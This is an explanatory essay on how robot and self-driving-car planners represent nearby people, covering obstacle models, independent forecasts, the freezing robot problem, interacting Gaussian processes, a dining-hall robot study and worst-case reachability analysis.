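# When AI planners treat nearby people as obstacles rather than as agents with goals

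## How a planner represents the people around it

A planner is the part of a robot, self-driving car or software agent that chooses its next actions. When people are nearby, the planner needs some model of what they will do, and engineers have built that model in very different ways. Some planners treat a person as a fixed object, like a pillar, or as an object moving on its own course. Others prepare for the worst thing the person could do, assume the person will give way, or treat the person as someone who is also assessing the machine. The choice affects whether a car gets stuck at a junction, cuts in on the driver behind, or passes without trouble.

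Treating people as obstacles has a long and fairly successful history. RHINO and MINERVA, two robots that guided visitors round museums in Bonn and Washington in 1997 and 1998, handled thousands of tour requests with navigation software that did not model how visitors behave. *Core Challenges of Social Robot Navigation* (Mavrogiannis, Baldini and colleagues, 2021), a survey of three decades of such work, judges this a practical way to avoid collisions, though robots built on it tend to block people's paths.

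*Driving is a Game* (Distelzweig, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that planners for self-driving cars now handle routine traffic almost perfectly with simple rules, but still struggle with lane changes and merges in dense city streets, where a driver has to both anticipate and influence other people. Software that forecasts the motion of road users has become very accurate, but most planners use the forecasts only to reject unsafe plans. One recent planner, which the paper builds on, forecasts that every surrounding road user will continue at constant velocity.

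### Sensing, prediction and planning

A delivery robot in a hospital corridor plans its path in a loop that typically runs several times a second. As a visitor walks towards it, its sensors estimate where the walls and the visitor are and how fast the visitor is moving. A prediction step uses those estimates to forecast where the visitor will be over the next few seconds. The planner compares candidate paths against the forecast, picks one, and sends only the first small piece of it to the motors. The loop then starts again with new measurements, so the robot has a chance to recover from a wrong forecast.

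To compare paths, the planner needs an objective, the quantity it tries to maximise. Researchers also call this the reward function, and many papers define a cost to minimise instead. The delivery robot's objective might combine reaching the ward quickly with not jolting the medicines. A constraint is a condition that a plan must satisfy even if breaking it would improve the objective, such as staying at least 50 centimetres from the visitor. The objective alone might favour passing at 40 centimetres to save ten seconds, but the constraint rules that out.

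Mavrogiannis and colleagues put these pieces into one formula. Slightly simplified, the robot looks for the path τ that minimises

c(τ) + λ · s(τ, τ̃)

subject to the path staying clear of the walls and of the space that other people will occupy. Here c is the robot's own cost, such as travel time, and s is a social cost, such as intruding on someone's personal space. The number λ sets how heavily the social cost weighs. The symbol τ̃ stands for the predicted paths of other people, and it appears in the constraint as well as in the social cost. So the half-metre rule protects the visitor only as well as the forecast does. A plan can keep its distance from the predicted visitor and still walk into the real one.

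Designers differ on what to put in the objective and what to make a constraint. Distelzweig and colleagues put safety in the objective, which is the sum of a distance term, a progress term and a comfort term. The distance term includes two adjustable penalties, one for paths that collide with another road user's path and one for paths that come too close. A large enough penalty behaves much like a constraint, but if the penalty is small, the planner will sometimes choose such a path for the sake of progress or comfort.

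One weakness of this loop is that it makes the forecast before the plan, so the forecast cannot depend on the plan. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) calls what the planner then receives "unalterable moving obstacles". A forecast that stays the same whatever the machine does is an independent prediction. In the corridor, such a forecast leaves out that the visitor will probably take one side if the robot drifts to the other early enough, a response every pedestrian relies on.

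Letting the forecast depend on the plan creates a circular problem, because the planner already needs the forecast to choose a plan. Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues (2026), in *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions*, handle this by sampling. Their planner draws many candidate paths for the car, generates several possible reactions from the surrounding traffic for each path, and scores each path against its own set of reactions. This takes far more computation than a single forecast, which is one reason some planners still forecast first and then plan.

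### Who counts as a bystander

A bystander is someone the machine affects who is not its user, passenger or operator. The visitor in the corridor is a bystander because they did not send for the medicines and have no control over the robot. On the road, bystanders include other drivers.

The term "bystander" originally had a narrower meaning. Scholtz's 2002 paper, *Evaluation Methods for Human-System Performance of Intelligent Systems*, sorted the people around a robot into five roles. A supervisor monitors the robot, an operator adjusts its control software or takes over the driving, and a mechanic works on its hardware. A teammate works alongside it and can give it commands within the existing plan. A bystander does not command or explicitly interact with the robot but has to coexist with it in the same physical space. Scholtz added that a bystander therefore needs some idea of how the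 robot behaves, but will certainly not have the display that a supervisor or operator could use to learn this.

A later review, *How to Communicate Robot Motion Intent* (2023), distinguishes collaborators from bystanders by purpose. A collaborator works on the same task as the robot, while a bystander shares neither its task nor its goal and only occupies an overlapping area. The review's example is also a meeting in a corridor, where the robot can move to one side and signal its path in advance. Other drivers are bystanders in this sense because an automated car is not working for them. They fit Scholtz's description less well, because they do interact with the car by braking, speeding up or leaving a gap.

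A bad plan can hurt both the car's passenger and the driver in the next lane, but only the passenger chose the trip. The car's objective is at least an attempt to describe what the passenger wants. It accounts for the other driver's interests only as far as a designer included them.

### Interaction as a two-party game

In the traditional set-up, a robot acts alone to collect reward and treats everything else as part of its environment. In *Robot Planning with Mathematical Models of Human State and Action* (2017), Anca Dragan, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, instead formulated the general problem as a game between two parties. In game theory, a game is any situation where each party's result depends on what both of them do, whether or not they are competing.

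The game has a joint state x, which describes the surroundings, the machine and the person together. At each moment the machine takes an action u_R and the person takes an action u_H (R for robot, H for human), and the two actions jointly carry the world into its next state. Each side has its own reward:

r_R(x, u_R, u_H) for the machine, and r_H(x, u_R, u_H) for the person.

Each reward depends on both the robot's and the person's actions. The robot adds up r_R over the period it plans for, and in this model, the person does the same with r_H. Dragan also gives each reward private parameters, such as how much of a hurry someone is in, which the other side may not know. In the corridor, x includes the walls and the positions and speeds of the robot and visitor. The actions are changes of pace and direction, and r_H covers goals such as reaching the right ward without anything brushing against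 the visitor's arm.

The modern complaint that planners treat humans as obstacles dates from this same period of Dragan's work. In 2016 Dragan published a paper with Dorsa Sadigh and others on cars that take account of their own effect on human drivers when planning. An essay followed, listed under 6 March 2017 in the *News RSS feed* of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). As quoted by Clark (2017) in *The Future of AI Needs To Have More People in It*, Dragan objected that autonomous cars treat pedestrians, other vehicles, rolling balls and windblown plastic bags all as moving obstacles to avoid, although people, unlike plastic bags, act on decisions. A WIRED article that October, excerpted in SwissCognitive's *to survive the streets robocars must learn to think like humans* (2017), used a tumbleweed for the comparison. The technical paper states most plainly that people "can't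 be treated as just obstacles that move", because they react to what the robot does.

For three reasons, Dragan also rejected having the planner model people as rational players who solve the game.

One difficulty is the amount of computation required. Fisac and colleagues needed eight numbers to describe the joint state of just two cars on a straight highway. If each number can take twenty values, there are more than 25 billion states to evaluate, before counting anyone's actions. To reduce the computation, they solved a simplified game over five seconds, in half-second steps, and used the result to guide a detailed plan for only the next half second. They also included only one human driver, because the computation grows exponentially with the number of vehicles.

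Another problem is that the game usually has more than one solution. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing its own choice alone. If the robot and the visitor both keep to their own right, they pass, and neither gains by switching. The same is true if both keep left. A perfect calculation would therefore return both answers without showing which one the visitor has in mind.

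I think readers of the slogan often miss the last reason, which would hold even with unlimited computing power. People do not make everyday decisions by solving games, so a planner that models them as perfect players instead of obstacles still represents them wrongly.

An inaccurate model of people can still be good enough for some purposes. In one of the experiments that Dragan summarises, 234 people recruited online solved routing puzzles with a simulated robot. The robot's software modelled each person as a perfect collaborator with exactly the robot's objective, which no participant was. Pairs finished significantly faster when the robot recomputed its joint plan each time the person reached a target than when it kept to the original plan and the person had to adapt. They did better still when the robot predicted the person's next target. However, the participants did share a goal with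 the robot, unlike a driver defending a gap in traffic.

### Six simplified people

Practical planners replace the person's side of the game with something easier to compute. The main replacements are these:

- **Fixed object:** the person stays where the sensors last placed them, and u_H drops out of the problem.
- **Independently moving object:** the person follows a forecast course, perhaps with probabilities attached, that is the same for every u_R.
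- **Worst case:** the person takes whichever physically possible u_H is most damaging to the machine's plan.
- **Best responder:** the person takes the machine's plan as settled and chooses the u_H that gives the highest r_H.
- **Strategic reasoner:** the person chooses u_H while expecting the machine to adjust to that choice in turn.
- **Learner:** the person's way of choosing u_H changes from one encounter to the next, as experience shows how the machine behaves.

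The best responder and the strategic reasoner also have noisy versions. In these, known as noisy rationality or the Boltzmann model, the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value to the person, so people are more likely to choose good actions but sometimes choose poor ones. Fisac and colleagues model their human driver this way.

A model further down the list is not necessarily better. Mustafa and colleagues sort current driving planners into four families and find a typical fault in each. Planners that predict first and plan afterwards are too cautious and may freeze, stopping because every path looks unsafe. Game-theoretic planners become too slow in dense traffic and assume a rationality that drivers often lack. Planners that condition the forecast on the car's own plan tend to be too aggressive, because they assume everyone else will make room. Planners in the fourth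 family make small probing moves to find out what another driver intends, but usually rely on oversimplified models of that driver. None of the four families accounts for people learning about the machine.

### Prediction and objective are separate questions

Predicting a person's behavior is separate from giving weight to their goals in the planner's objective, and a planner can do either one well and the other badly.

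In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan, Dragan and colleagues (2018) distinguish how a planner optimises around people from what it optimises. They observe that a selfish objective did little harm when cars only predicted people's movements and stayed out of the way, but led cars to cut drivers off once planners began to predict how people would react to them. In one of their simulations, a car that gives no weight to the other driver's inconvenience merges into a small gap because it correctly predicts that the human will brake.

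A planner that models the person as a best responder needs a good estimate of what the person wants, r_H, to work out u_H, but it may use that estimate for nothing else. No part of r_H enters r_R unless a designer puts it there. Fisac and colleagues make the same point in defence of game-theoretic planning, arguing that solving the game does not in itself make a car aggressive, because the car's behaviour depends on an objective that may include the comfort and safety of others.

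Conversely, a robot can give some weight to a person's comfort while predicting only crudely how that person will react. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe robots that keep out of people's personal space but still treat prediction and planning as separate steps. They also note that their social cost is general enough to describe behaviour ranging from considerate to hostile.

A planner can avoid collisions without taking other people's goals into account. It may never touch anyone and still make every driver it meets brake. Early work that modelled people's reactions did not resolve this. The driving study that Dragan reports found that modelling those reactions brought significantly higher reward *for the robot* than treating people as obstacles. The essay quoted by Clark discusses what machines should optimise in terms of the people a robot is helping, and leaves open how to treat bystanders'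 goals.

### A car, a driver and one gap

A small example makes the models easier to compare. An automated car needs to move into the next lane, where a human driver is coming up from behind. The car can Merge now or Wait. The driver can Yield (slow down to open a gap) or Hold (keep the same speed). In each cell, the first number is the car's payoff and the second is the driver's.

| | Driver: Yield | Driver: Hold |
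|---|---|---|
| **Car: Merge** | 10, −2 | −100, −100 |
| **Car: Wait** | 0, −2 | 0, 0 |

If the car merges and the driver yields, the car gains 10 for getting where it needs to go and the driver loses 2 for braking. If the car merges and the driver holds, they crash and each loses 100. If the car waits and the driver holds, neither gains or loses anything. If the car waits and the driver yields, the driver loses 2 for braking unnecessarily.

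The numbers are invented for illustration, with a crash much worse than a delay and braking only a small nuisance. The table also doesn't set a common unit for the two columns of interests, so someone has to judge whether the car's 10 outweighs the driver's 2.

In the game, x is the current position and speed of the two vehicles, u_R is Merge or Wait, and u_H is Yield or Hold. A prediction consists of two probabilities, the chance that the driver yields if the car merges and the chance that the driver yields if the car waits. These are equal by definition if the prediction is independent of the car's action, but can differ if the model lets the driver react. The car's objective is specified separately from the prediction, and its payoff for a successful merge is 10 whether braking lowers the driver's payoff by 2 or 50. In this table, the driver's losses can therefore affect the car's choice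 only through what they imply about the driver's next move.

The table leaves out much of real driving. It gives the car and the driver one move each, but a real car can edge over and watch what happens, as Mustafa and colleagues point out human drivers do. The table also doesn't specify who moves first or whether the driver can see the car's choice before making their own, so each model of the driver has to include its own assumptions about both.

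## People as obstacles that do not react

The simplest way to fill in the driver's side of the payoff table is to assume that nothing the car does will change what the driver does. *Sparse Interacting Gaussian Processes* (2017) describes almost every study of robots among people before 2010 as taking this approach, which it calls "predict-then-act". Software that takes this approach may assume that a person stays still, extend their current motion in a straight line, or predict their movement with a neural network trained on recorded pedestrians.

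### From map cells to learned forecasts

Many robots keep a map that divides the floor into small cells, each marked free or occupied. A person standing at a counter fills a few cells, just as the counter does, and the planner finds a way round both. When the person walks off, the next scan clears the old cells and fills new ones. A slow robot with good brakes has time to respond, because a person walking at a normal pace of 1.3 metres per second covers only 13 centimetres between scans taken ten times a second. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) reports that the museum guide RHINO used a method called the dynamic window approach. This method considers only the speeds and turns that the robot can reach in the next moment, discards any that would not let the robot stop in time, and picks the best of the rest.

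A planner that represents a person as a fixed cell does not predict where the person will move, so the robot may head for a gap just as someone is about to step into it. Mavrogiannis and colleagues describe a common result called the "reciprocal dance". The robot fails to predict the person's step, its move surprises the person, the person reacts unpredictably, and the two sway from side to side for a while. The mistake is much more serious at road speeds, and an automated test car made a form of it before the fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

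A modest improvement is to assume that people will keep walking as they are walking now. If a person is at position p_H with velocity v_H, the constant-velocity forecast puts them at p_H + v_H·t after t seconds. From this a planner can work out the person's velocity obstacle, which is the set of robot velocities that would lead to a collision:

VO = { v : |(p_R + v·t) − (p_H + v_H·t)| < r_R + r_H for some t between 0 and T }

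Here p_R is the robot's position, r_R and r_H are the radii of circles around the robot and the person, and T is how far ahead the planner looks. The planner picks the velocity outside this set that is closest to the one it would otherwise choose.

Suppose the hospital robot and the visitor are 4 metres apart, heading straight at each other at 1 metre per second each, and their radii add up to 60 centimetres. The robot then needs a sideways speed of about 0.3 metres per second to get clear. This assumes the robot does all of the avoiding. If the visitor steps to the same side, the velocity obstacle moves with them and the robot has to recalculate.

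With a dozen people nearby, their velocity obstacles can together rule out every velocity the robot is capable of. The reciprocal velocity obstacle responds to this by assuming that each party will do its share of the avoiding, which works very well between robots running the same program. Trautman tried extensively to use it among people and found it unsafe even with a single pedestrian, partly because noisy tracking made the robot erratic and partly because people don't choose their velocities by the program's rule.

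Neural networks can forecast turns and swerves that straight-line forecasts miss. *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds* (Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa, 2023) uses Social GAN, a network that takes the recent positions of everyone in a scene and generates possible continuations. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic and colleagues, 2025) describes a delivery robot with a much smaller network that runs in under 10 milliseconds. Such networks learn how pedestrians adjust to one another, but they are grouped here with map cells because the planner still receives finished paths. On the delivery robot, each step of the plan has to stay at least r_R + r_H, the sum of the robot's and the person's radii, from each person's forecast position.

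Trautman writes the general problem in a way that shows exactly where the independence comes in. Slightly simplified, the planner looks for the robot path f_R with the lowest expected cost

J(f_R) = ∫ c(f_R, f) · p(f | z) df

where f stands for the paths of all the people, z for everything the sensors have recorded so far, and c for the cost of the robot taking f_R while the people take f. The robot's path appears in c, which is how the planner registers a collision. It doesn't appear in p(f | z), so the chance that someone steps left is the same for every path the robot might take. The forecaster that Poddar and colleagues used does include the robot's own recent movement in z. The next forecast can therefore reflect what the robot has just done, but it still gives the planner no way to compare how people would respond to two different plans.

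### The merge with an independent forecast

In the merging example, a planner that treats the driver behind as a fixed object predicts that the gap will stay open, so it values merging at the full 10 and merges. If the driver holds speed, both lose 100. A planner that uses a constant-velocity forecast instead treats the driver as certain to hold speed, so it values merging at −100 and waits.

A learned forecast falls somewhere between. Let p be the probability that the driver yields, the same whether or not the car merges. Then merging is worth

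10p − 100(1 − p) = 110p − 100

and waiting is worth 0. So the car merges only if p is above 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose that in ordinary traffic drivers brake unprompted one time in ten, and the forecaster has learned this correctly. Merging is then worth −89. The car waits, the same sum comes out for the next driver, and in steady traffic the car waits forever.

The forecaster's statistics are correct, but the planner needed the chance that a driver yields *if the car starts to merge*. If 95 drivers in 100 would yield, merging is worth 4.5 and the car should merge. Waiting never produces the evidence that would correct the mistake, because drivers have no reason to brake for a car that stays in its own lane, so the figure of one in ten keeps looking right.

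The car isn't waiting out of consideration, either. A car with a purely selfish objective would wait just as long.

### Why better forecasts do not cure freezing

Pete Trautman and Andreas Krause described the same failure in robots in *Unfreezing the robot* (2010) and called it the freezing robot problem. The robot stops or makes needless detours even though a usable path typically exists. Trautman later expanded the argument in his doctoral thesis at the California Institute of Technology.

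It begins with how uncertainty grows. A standard constant-velocity forecaster, the Kalman filter, carries a matrix Σ that describes how unsure it is about a person's position and speed. Looking one step further ahead changes this to

Σ_next = A Σ Aᵀ + W

where A moves the person forward at their current velocity and W allows for random changes of pace. A new measurement would shrink Σ again, but there are no measurements of the future. If the planner knows someone's velocity to within 0.3 metres per second, then four seconds ahead that person could be anywhere in a circle 2.4 metres across, before counting any change of mind. Two people side by side are enough to block a corridor four metres wide.

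The natural response is to forecast each person better, as much of the work before 2010 tried to do. Some researchers built more detailed models of individual walkers. Others kept the uncertainty down to the level of sensor noise, reasoning that the robot would soon replan anyway. Both approaches help in sparse crowds.

Trautman then supposes that the planner knows every person's future path exactly, so the integral disappears and the cost of a robot path is just its cost against those known paths. The robot has to find a route through the space they leave free. Adding people to the same room can raise the cost of the best route but never lower it. Uncertainty raises the cost further, because the planner has to account for each person being in more places. Perfect forecasting is therefore the best case, and the robot still freezes if the crowd is dense enough.

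Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder down a corridor can block a robot that doesn't expect them to move aside. They leave no gap, so the robot takes a long detour or stops, although they would have let it through.

In this argument, "perfect" forecasts are perfect for people whose paths do not depend on the robot. To predict what would really happen, including people making room for the robot, a forecaster would have to know what the robot was about to do. The argument also gives no figure for how dense the crowd must be, which only an experiment could supply.

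### Interacting Gaussian processes

People get through crowds by making room for each other. In video of pedestrians outside a university building in Zurich, a group walking abreast opens a gap only because someone is approaching from the other direction. *Unfreezing the robot* called this joint collision avoidance. Trautman's thesis builds it into a planner by treating the robot as one more member of the crowd and predicting everyone's movements together. Trautman rejected another approach, which assumes that everyone will give way to whatever path the robot picks, because it was likely to make the robot obnoxious and possibly dangerous.

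The method is called interacting Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process, as used here, is a probability distribution over smooth paths. Each person gets one, based on their movement so far, and so does the robot. The model multiplies these together along with an extra factor ψ:

p(f_R, f | z) = (1/Z) · ψ(f_R, f) · p(f_R | z) · p(f_1 | z) · … · p(f_n | z)

Z just makes the probabilities add up to one. The factor ψ penalises close approach. For every pair of agents and every moment in the forecast, it contributes a term

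1 − α · exp(−d² / 2h²)

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin, and α, between 0.9 and 0.99, sets the strength of the effect. With α at 0.99, two paths that meet at the same spot at the same time get multiplied by 0.01. At a distance of h the term is about 0.4, and at three times h it is about 0.99, so people that far apart barely affect each other.

The software samples many possible paths for the robot and each person, weights each combination of paths by ψ, and looks for the most probable one. The robot takes the first step of its own path in that combination, and then the software repeats the calculation. If someone keeps walking straight at the robot, the new observations gradually outweigh the assumption that they will make room, and the robot goes round them.

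The merging example shows what the extra factor does. Treat a crash as two paths meeting, so that ψ multiplies the combination of Merge and Hold by 1 − α and leaves the others alone. The driver still brakes unprompted one time in ten. With α at 0.99, the two outcomes of merging now have weights of 0.1 for Yield and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for Hold. Given that the car merges, the driver yields with probability 0.1/0.109, or about 92%. That is just over the threshold, and merging is worth about +0.9 instead of −89. (The real method picks the most probable combination and doesn't weigh payoffs, but the dependence between car and driver enters in the same way.)

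With α at 0.9, however, the probability of yielding is only 53%, and merging is worth −42. Both values of α are within the range that the thesis used, but they give opposite answers. One of the inventors later made a similar complaint in *Real Time Crowd Navigation from First Principles of Probability Theory* (Trautman and Patel, 2020), which argues that tuned numbers like these contain an unjustified assumption about how much people will give way. Its revised method computes the coupling from the individual forecasts.

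An early test on the Zurich video gave modestly encouraging results. Trautman gave two planners the same start and finish as a real pedestrian in each of ten crowded scenes. The planner without the interaction factor took paths about 6% longer than the pedestrians' on average, while the interacting planner's were about 2% shorter. But the people in the video were making room for the pedestrian, and neither planner could affect them. Trautman still needed to test a robot among people to find out whether they would make room for it.

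### The dining-hall study

Trautman ran the experiment at lunchtime in Caltech's Chandler dining hall. A wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.3 metres per second had to travel 6 metres between the buffet, the pizza counter and the soda fountain. Three pairs of ceiling cameras tracked the diners, rather than the robot's own sensors. Signs at the entrances said that a robot would be present, but nobody told people how to behave. An early version of the robot was so small that diners didn't notice it in a crowd, so it gained extra camera arms, a tablet for a face and a sun hat.

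The study collected 488 runs from roughly 800 attempts in about three months of testing. Eighty of those runs used a reactive planner that drove in a straight line and adjusted only its speed.

| Controller | Runs | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Non-cooperative planner | 126 | 63% |
| Interacting planner, one goal per person | 89 | 28% |
| Interacting planner, several possible goals per person | 108 | 19% |
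| Human driving the robot remotely | 85 | none |

The non-cooperative planner was unsafe more than three times as often as the best interacting planner. It tended to creep along the walls to avoid people it did not expect to move aside, and the robot steered too imprecisely to do that safely. The one-goal planner forecast each individual more crudely than the non-cooperative planner did, but it was less than half as likely to be unsafe. This is the most direct evidence in the study that modelling cooperation mattered more than forecasting individuals well.

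The reactive planner came closest to literally freezing in place. In a dense crowd it hardly moved until people had drifted away, and it never completed a run at an average density above 0.55 people per square metre.

The threefold difference somewhat overstates the gap, because the non-cooperative planner happened to meet more of the densest crowds. Trautman reports failure rates by density, and these imply that about 32% of the best interacting planner's runs would have been unsafe if it had faced the same mix of crowds. The gap would then be about two to one. Both planners almost always failed above 0.8 people per square metre, when diners stood nearly shoulder to shoulder. The best interacting planner failed in all five of its runs and the non-cooperative planner in 15 of 16.

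The thesis reports that the best planner performed comparably with human remote drivers at densities approaching 1 person per square metre. It was nearly as fast as they were at most densities. But the comparison of travel times covers only completed runs, and nobody ever had to stop a human driver for safety.

A run could be judged "unsafe" without a collision. The monitor hit the emergency stop if the robot came within a metre of something and neither the robot nor the person in its way seemed to be avoiding a collision. The monitor was always Trautman, who had designed the interacting planners and knew which planner was running. He also walked within a few metres of the robot, which probably changed how diners treated it. He tried to behave the same way on every run, but the result would have been much stronger with an independent monitor who didn't know which planner was in control. He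 also built the non-cooperative planner, as a stand-in for several published methods that he didn't run.

I doubt bias explains a gap this large, especially since the wall-hugging follows directly from the theory. But later papers tend to give the exact ratio more weight than it deserves.

### When an independent forecast is good enough

The main argument for forecasting each person independently is that it saves computation. If each person can move in one of eight directions at each step, as Trautman and Patel suppose, five people over ten steps have 8⁵⁰ possible joint futures. An independent planner can instead make five separate calculations, one for each person. Even in the dining hall, the interacting planners considered only the five people most likely to collide with the robot.

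Modelling how people react may also add little in a sparse crowd, where a robot has room to plan around people one at a time, as Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal (2026) note in *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash*. They find planning difficult above 1 person per square metre, where avoiding one person can push the robot into the path of another.

A planner can also try to keep the robot out of places where it would freeze. *Frozone* (Sathyamoorthy, Patel and colleagues, 2020) does this without assuming that people will cooperate. It forecasts where nearby pedestrians will be a short time ahead, picks out those whose movement could box the robot in, and draws the smallest convex shape that contains their predicted positions. It then turns the robot by the smallest angle that avoids this zone, passing behind people where possible. A separate learned policy handles ordinary collision avoidance.

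They report over 80% less freezing than earlier methods in challenging scenarios. They also concede that freezing is hard to avoid completely above a certain density unless people cooperate, and they aim at crowds of up to 1 person per square metre. They describe indoor scenarios with more than 2 people per square metre, but Zhang and colleagues list the highest density in the evaluation as 0.1, so it is unclear how dense the tests were. A detour also needs free space, so it helps much less in a corridor or at the end of a merging lane than in a lobby.

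Fast replanning, another common defence, catches many forecast errors, but the planners in the dining hall also replanned about ten times a second, and the non-cooperative one still failed. Replanning lets a robot use people's reactions once they have happened, but a robot stopped at the edge of a crowd, like the car waiting in its lane, gives people little to react to.

Poddar and colleagues tested whether more accurate forecasts improve navigation in practice, using a self-balancing robot in a laboratory space of 3.6 by 4.5 metres. In some trials three people walked naturally between the corners, in others one person walked straight ahead without avoiding the robot, and in others one person suddenly doubled back. They ran the same planner with either a constant-velocity forecast or Social GAN. With three people walking naturally, Social GAN cut the average forecast error from 39 to 26 centimetres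 when it generated twenty possible futures. It produced no statistically significant improvement in safety or travel time in any condition.

This result supports both sides to some extent. Defenders of simple forecasts can take it to mean that constant velocity is good enough, while critics of independence would expect it from the freezing argument. Poddar and colleagues offer two explanations. Forecast errors were still often close to a metre, which is a lot in such a small space, and the forecasts probably stopped being valid whenever the robot left the path that the network had predicted for it. With only 10 to 20 trials per planner in each condition, the study could also have missed a moderate benefit. Several participants said informally that the robot felt safer and more comfortable with Social GAN, which neither measure captured.

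Other results are more favourable to better forecasts. On the delivery robot that Aslam and colleagues tested, a learned forecast increased the closest distance to a pedestrian from 31 to 50 centimetres with one person present, and from 19 to 26 with three. The robot was also faster with one person, but slower with two or three, taking 25 seconds instead of 20 with two. These figures come from 20 runs with people walking set routes, so each comparison rests on three or four runs per method. In simulation, *Multi-Transmotion* (2024) reports that adding a learned forecast cut collisions from 1.93% to 0.39% and travel time by about 2%. The baseline was the same navigator without the added forecast, so the result doesn't show that a learned forecast beats a straight-line one.

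In *SICNav-Diffusion* (2025), the forecaster that led to the best navigation did not consistently have the best accuracy scores. It differed from the others by forecasting people jointly, which hints at the kind of improvement that matters. I read these studies as showing that forecasting helps up to a point, beyond which average error is a poor guide to how well a robot will get through a crowd.

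### Crowd navigation in 2025 and 2026

Freezing is still a problem, but recent planners can often avoid it by accepting some other drawback. Zhang and colleagues simulated a robot in a space of 3 by 3 metres with up to 21 pedestrians, or 2.33 per square metre, more than twice the density of the dining hall. A widely used geometric method called ORCA, a relative of reciprocal velocity obstacles, stayed safe but often froze. Their learned policy reached the goal in over 99% of runs, but 14% of runs included a collision.

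The robot moves more freely partly because its training reward reduces the penalty for entering someone's personal space as the crowd gets thicker. Without that reduction, heavy penalties for getting close to people can teach a robot to stand still. The change may be reasonable, since people in a packed room also tolerate less space, but it is a different fix from predicting that they will step aside.

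Many published results provide little evidence about dense crowds. Of the ten earlier learning-based methods that Zhang and colleagues list, six were originally tested at densities of no more than 0.1 people per square metre. Even sparse crowds cause trouble for some current systems. In *SNAP* (2026), the success rate in simulation fell from 82.0% with 10 pedestrians to 73.2% with 16, or about one person per 34 square metres of usable floor. The robot could see only a 5-by-5-metre square around itself, so a fast walker could reach it soon after coming into view.

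*EvoPlan* (2026) used Nav2, a standard open-source navigation package, to steer a simulated robot through growing crowds. Once every route entered someone's personal space, the robot passed closer to people to keep moving instead of freezing. With 50 pedestrians, it averaged about 2.5 collisions per run because the planner couldn't find a way through dense clusters in the time available for replanning.

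Some researchers leave human cooperation out on purpose. In *Diffusion Policies for Short-Horizon Planning in Robot Crowd Navigation* (2026), the simulated people do not react to the robot, so that it can't learn to barge through and rely on them to move. This is a sensible precaution, but it also removes the cooperation that the dining-hall planners depended on.

Trials among real people have become more ambitious, though most are demonstrations. *Deploying SICNav in the Field* (2025) describes a planner that models interaction with pedestrians and gives preliminary results from a university campus in Munich. *Learning Robot Visual Navigation in Crowds via Intention-Aware Scene Representations* (2026) reports successful runs in an outdoor gym, a subway station and a shopping mall, including one of 109 metres. In the gym, people often blocked the robot's path, and it turned aside to let them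 pass.

The closest recent counterpart to the dining hall is probably *HiCrowd* (2026), which sent a robot across a busy science museum 20 times during a holiday. The robot often had to get past about ten people, and it never froze or had a significant collision. For safety, it moved only while a supervisor held a handle on top of it, so the visitors who made way may have been responding mainly to the supervisor.

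## People as worst cases

An independent forecast can fail when a person does something the forecaster considered unlikely. Worst-case planning avoids this by not estimating likelihoods. Instead, it makes safety a constraint that a plan must satisfy for every physically possible human action u_H. Koschi, Pek and colleagues, who work on predicting pedestrians for automated cars, argue that this kind of planning stays safe even when people depart from the most likely prediction.

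### The space a pedestrian could reach

A forward reachable set contains every position that a person could occupy at a given future moment. Suppose a pedestrian can move at up to 2 metres per second and change direction instantly. The set is then a circle around their starting point, and its radius grows by 2 metres each second. If they start in the middle of a passage 10 metres wide, the space beside them disappears quickly:

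| Time ahead | Radius of the circle | Free width on each side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 m | 3 m |
| 2 seconds | 4 m | 1 m |
| 3 seconds | 6 m | none |

The circle touches both walls after 2.5 seconds. After three seconds it blocks the full width of the passage for about 3.3 metres in each direction. If the pedestrian starts against one wall, the circle leaves a 4-metre strip clear along the other. The person will take up perhaps half a metre of the passage's width, but the planner can't predict which half-metre.

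After four seconds this circle is 16 metres across, compared with 2.4 metres for the forecast in the previous section, which assumed the person's velocity was known to within 0.3 metres per second. Leung, Schmerling and colleagues (2020), in *On Infusing Reachability-Based Safety Assurance within Planning Frameworks for Human-Robot Vehicle Interactions*, explain that planners deal with this growth by computing the set only a short time ahead and updating it often. Over longer periods the planner may find no permissible path, which is another way it can freeze. *Data-Driven Reachability Analysis of Pedestrians Using Behavior Modes* (2023) gives the example of one pedestrian on a zebra crossing whose oversized set holds up two automated vehicles. It proposes building smaller sets from recordings of how pedestrians move.

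### Avoiding collisions as a pursuit game

The circle is also too cautious because it leaves out the machine's ability to react later, which Hamilton–Jacobi reachability includes. The tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the method as a game in which one player steers away from a collision and the other steers towards it. Around people, the machine is the first player and the person is the second.

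Let ℓ(x) be the gap between the machine and the person in state x, negative if they overlap. The value of a state is

V(x) = max over u_R, min over u_H, of the smallest ℓ that occurs before time T

where both sides keep choosing from moment to moment. If V is positive, the machine can stay clear of the person whatever they do. If V is zero or less, a determined pursuer can force a collision. The states of this second kind form the backward reachable set, which the machine has to keep out of.

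Software computes V backwards from the collision states. At each earlier state it looks for the machine's action with the best guaranteed effect on V:

max over u_R, min over u_H, of ∇V · f(x, u_R, u_H)

Here f describes how the state changes, and ∇V describes how the value varies between neighbouring states. The machine can store the answers and look them up while moving.

The person has a small advantage in this game because they see the machine's current action before choosing their own, although they can't see its future actions. A guarantee has to cover whichever of the person's possible actions is worst for what the machine has chosen. As Bansal and colleagues point out, this doesn't mean that anyone is actually trying to hit the machine. *Estimation-Aware Reachability* (2026) still uses the same rule, and calls the resulting notion of safety conservative.

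Two cars driving side by side show how this differs from the growing circle. The neighbouring car could soon be anywhere in either lane, so a planner using forward sets would back off at once. V can stay positive, because the machine can swerve if the neighbour does. This works only if the machine is roughly as capable as its pursuer, which is why Leung and colleagues gave both cars the same limits on power, steering and grip. A hospital robot that moves at 1 metre per second can't outrun the 2-metre-per-second pedestrian, so in the open it has no plan that is safe forever.

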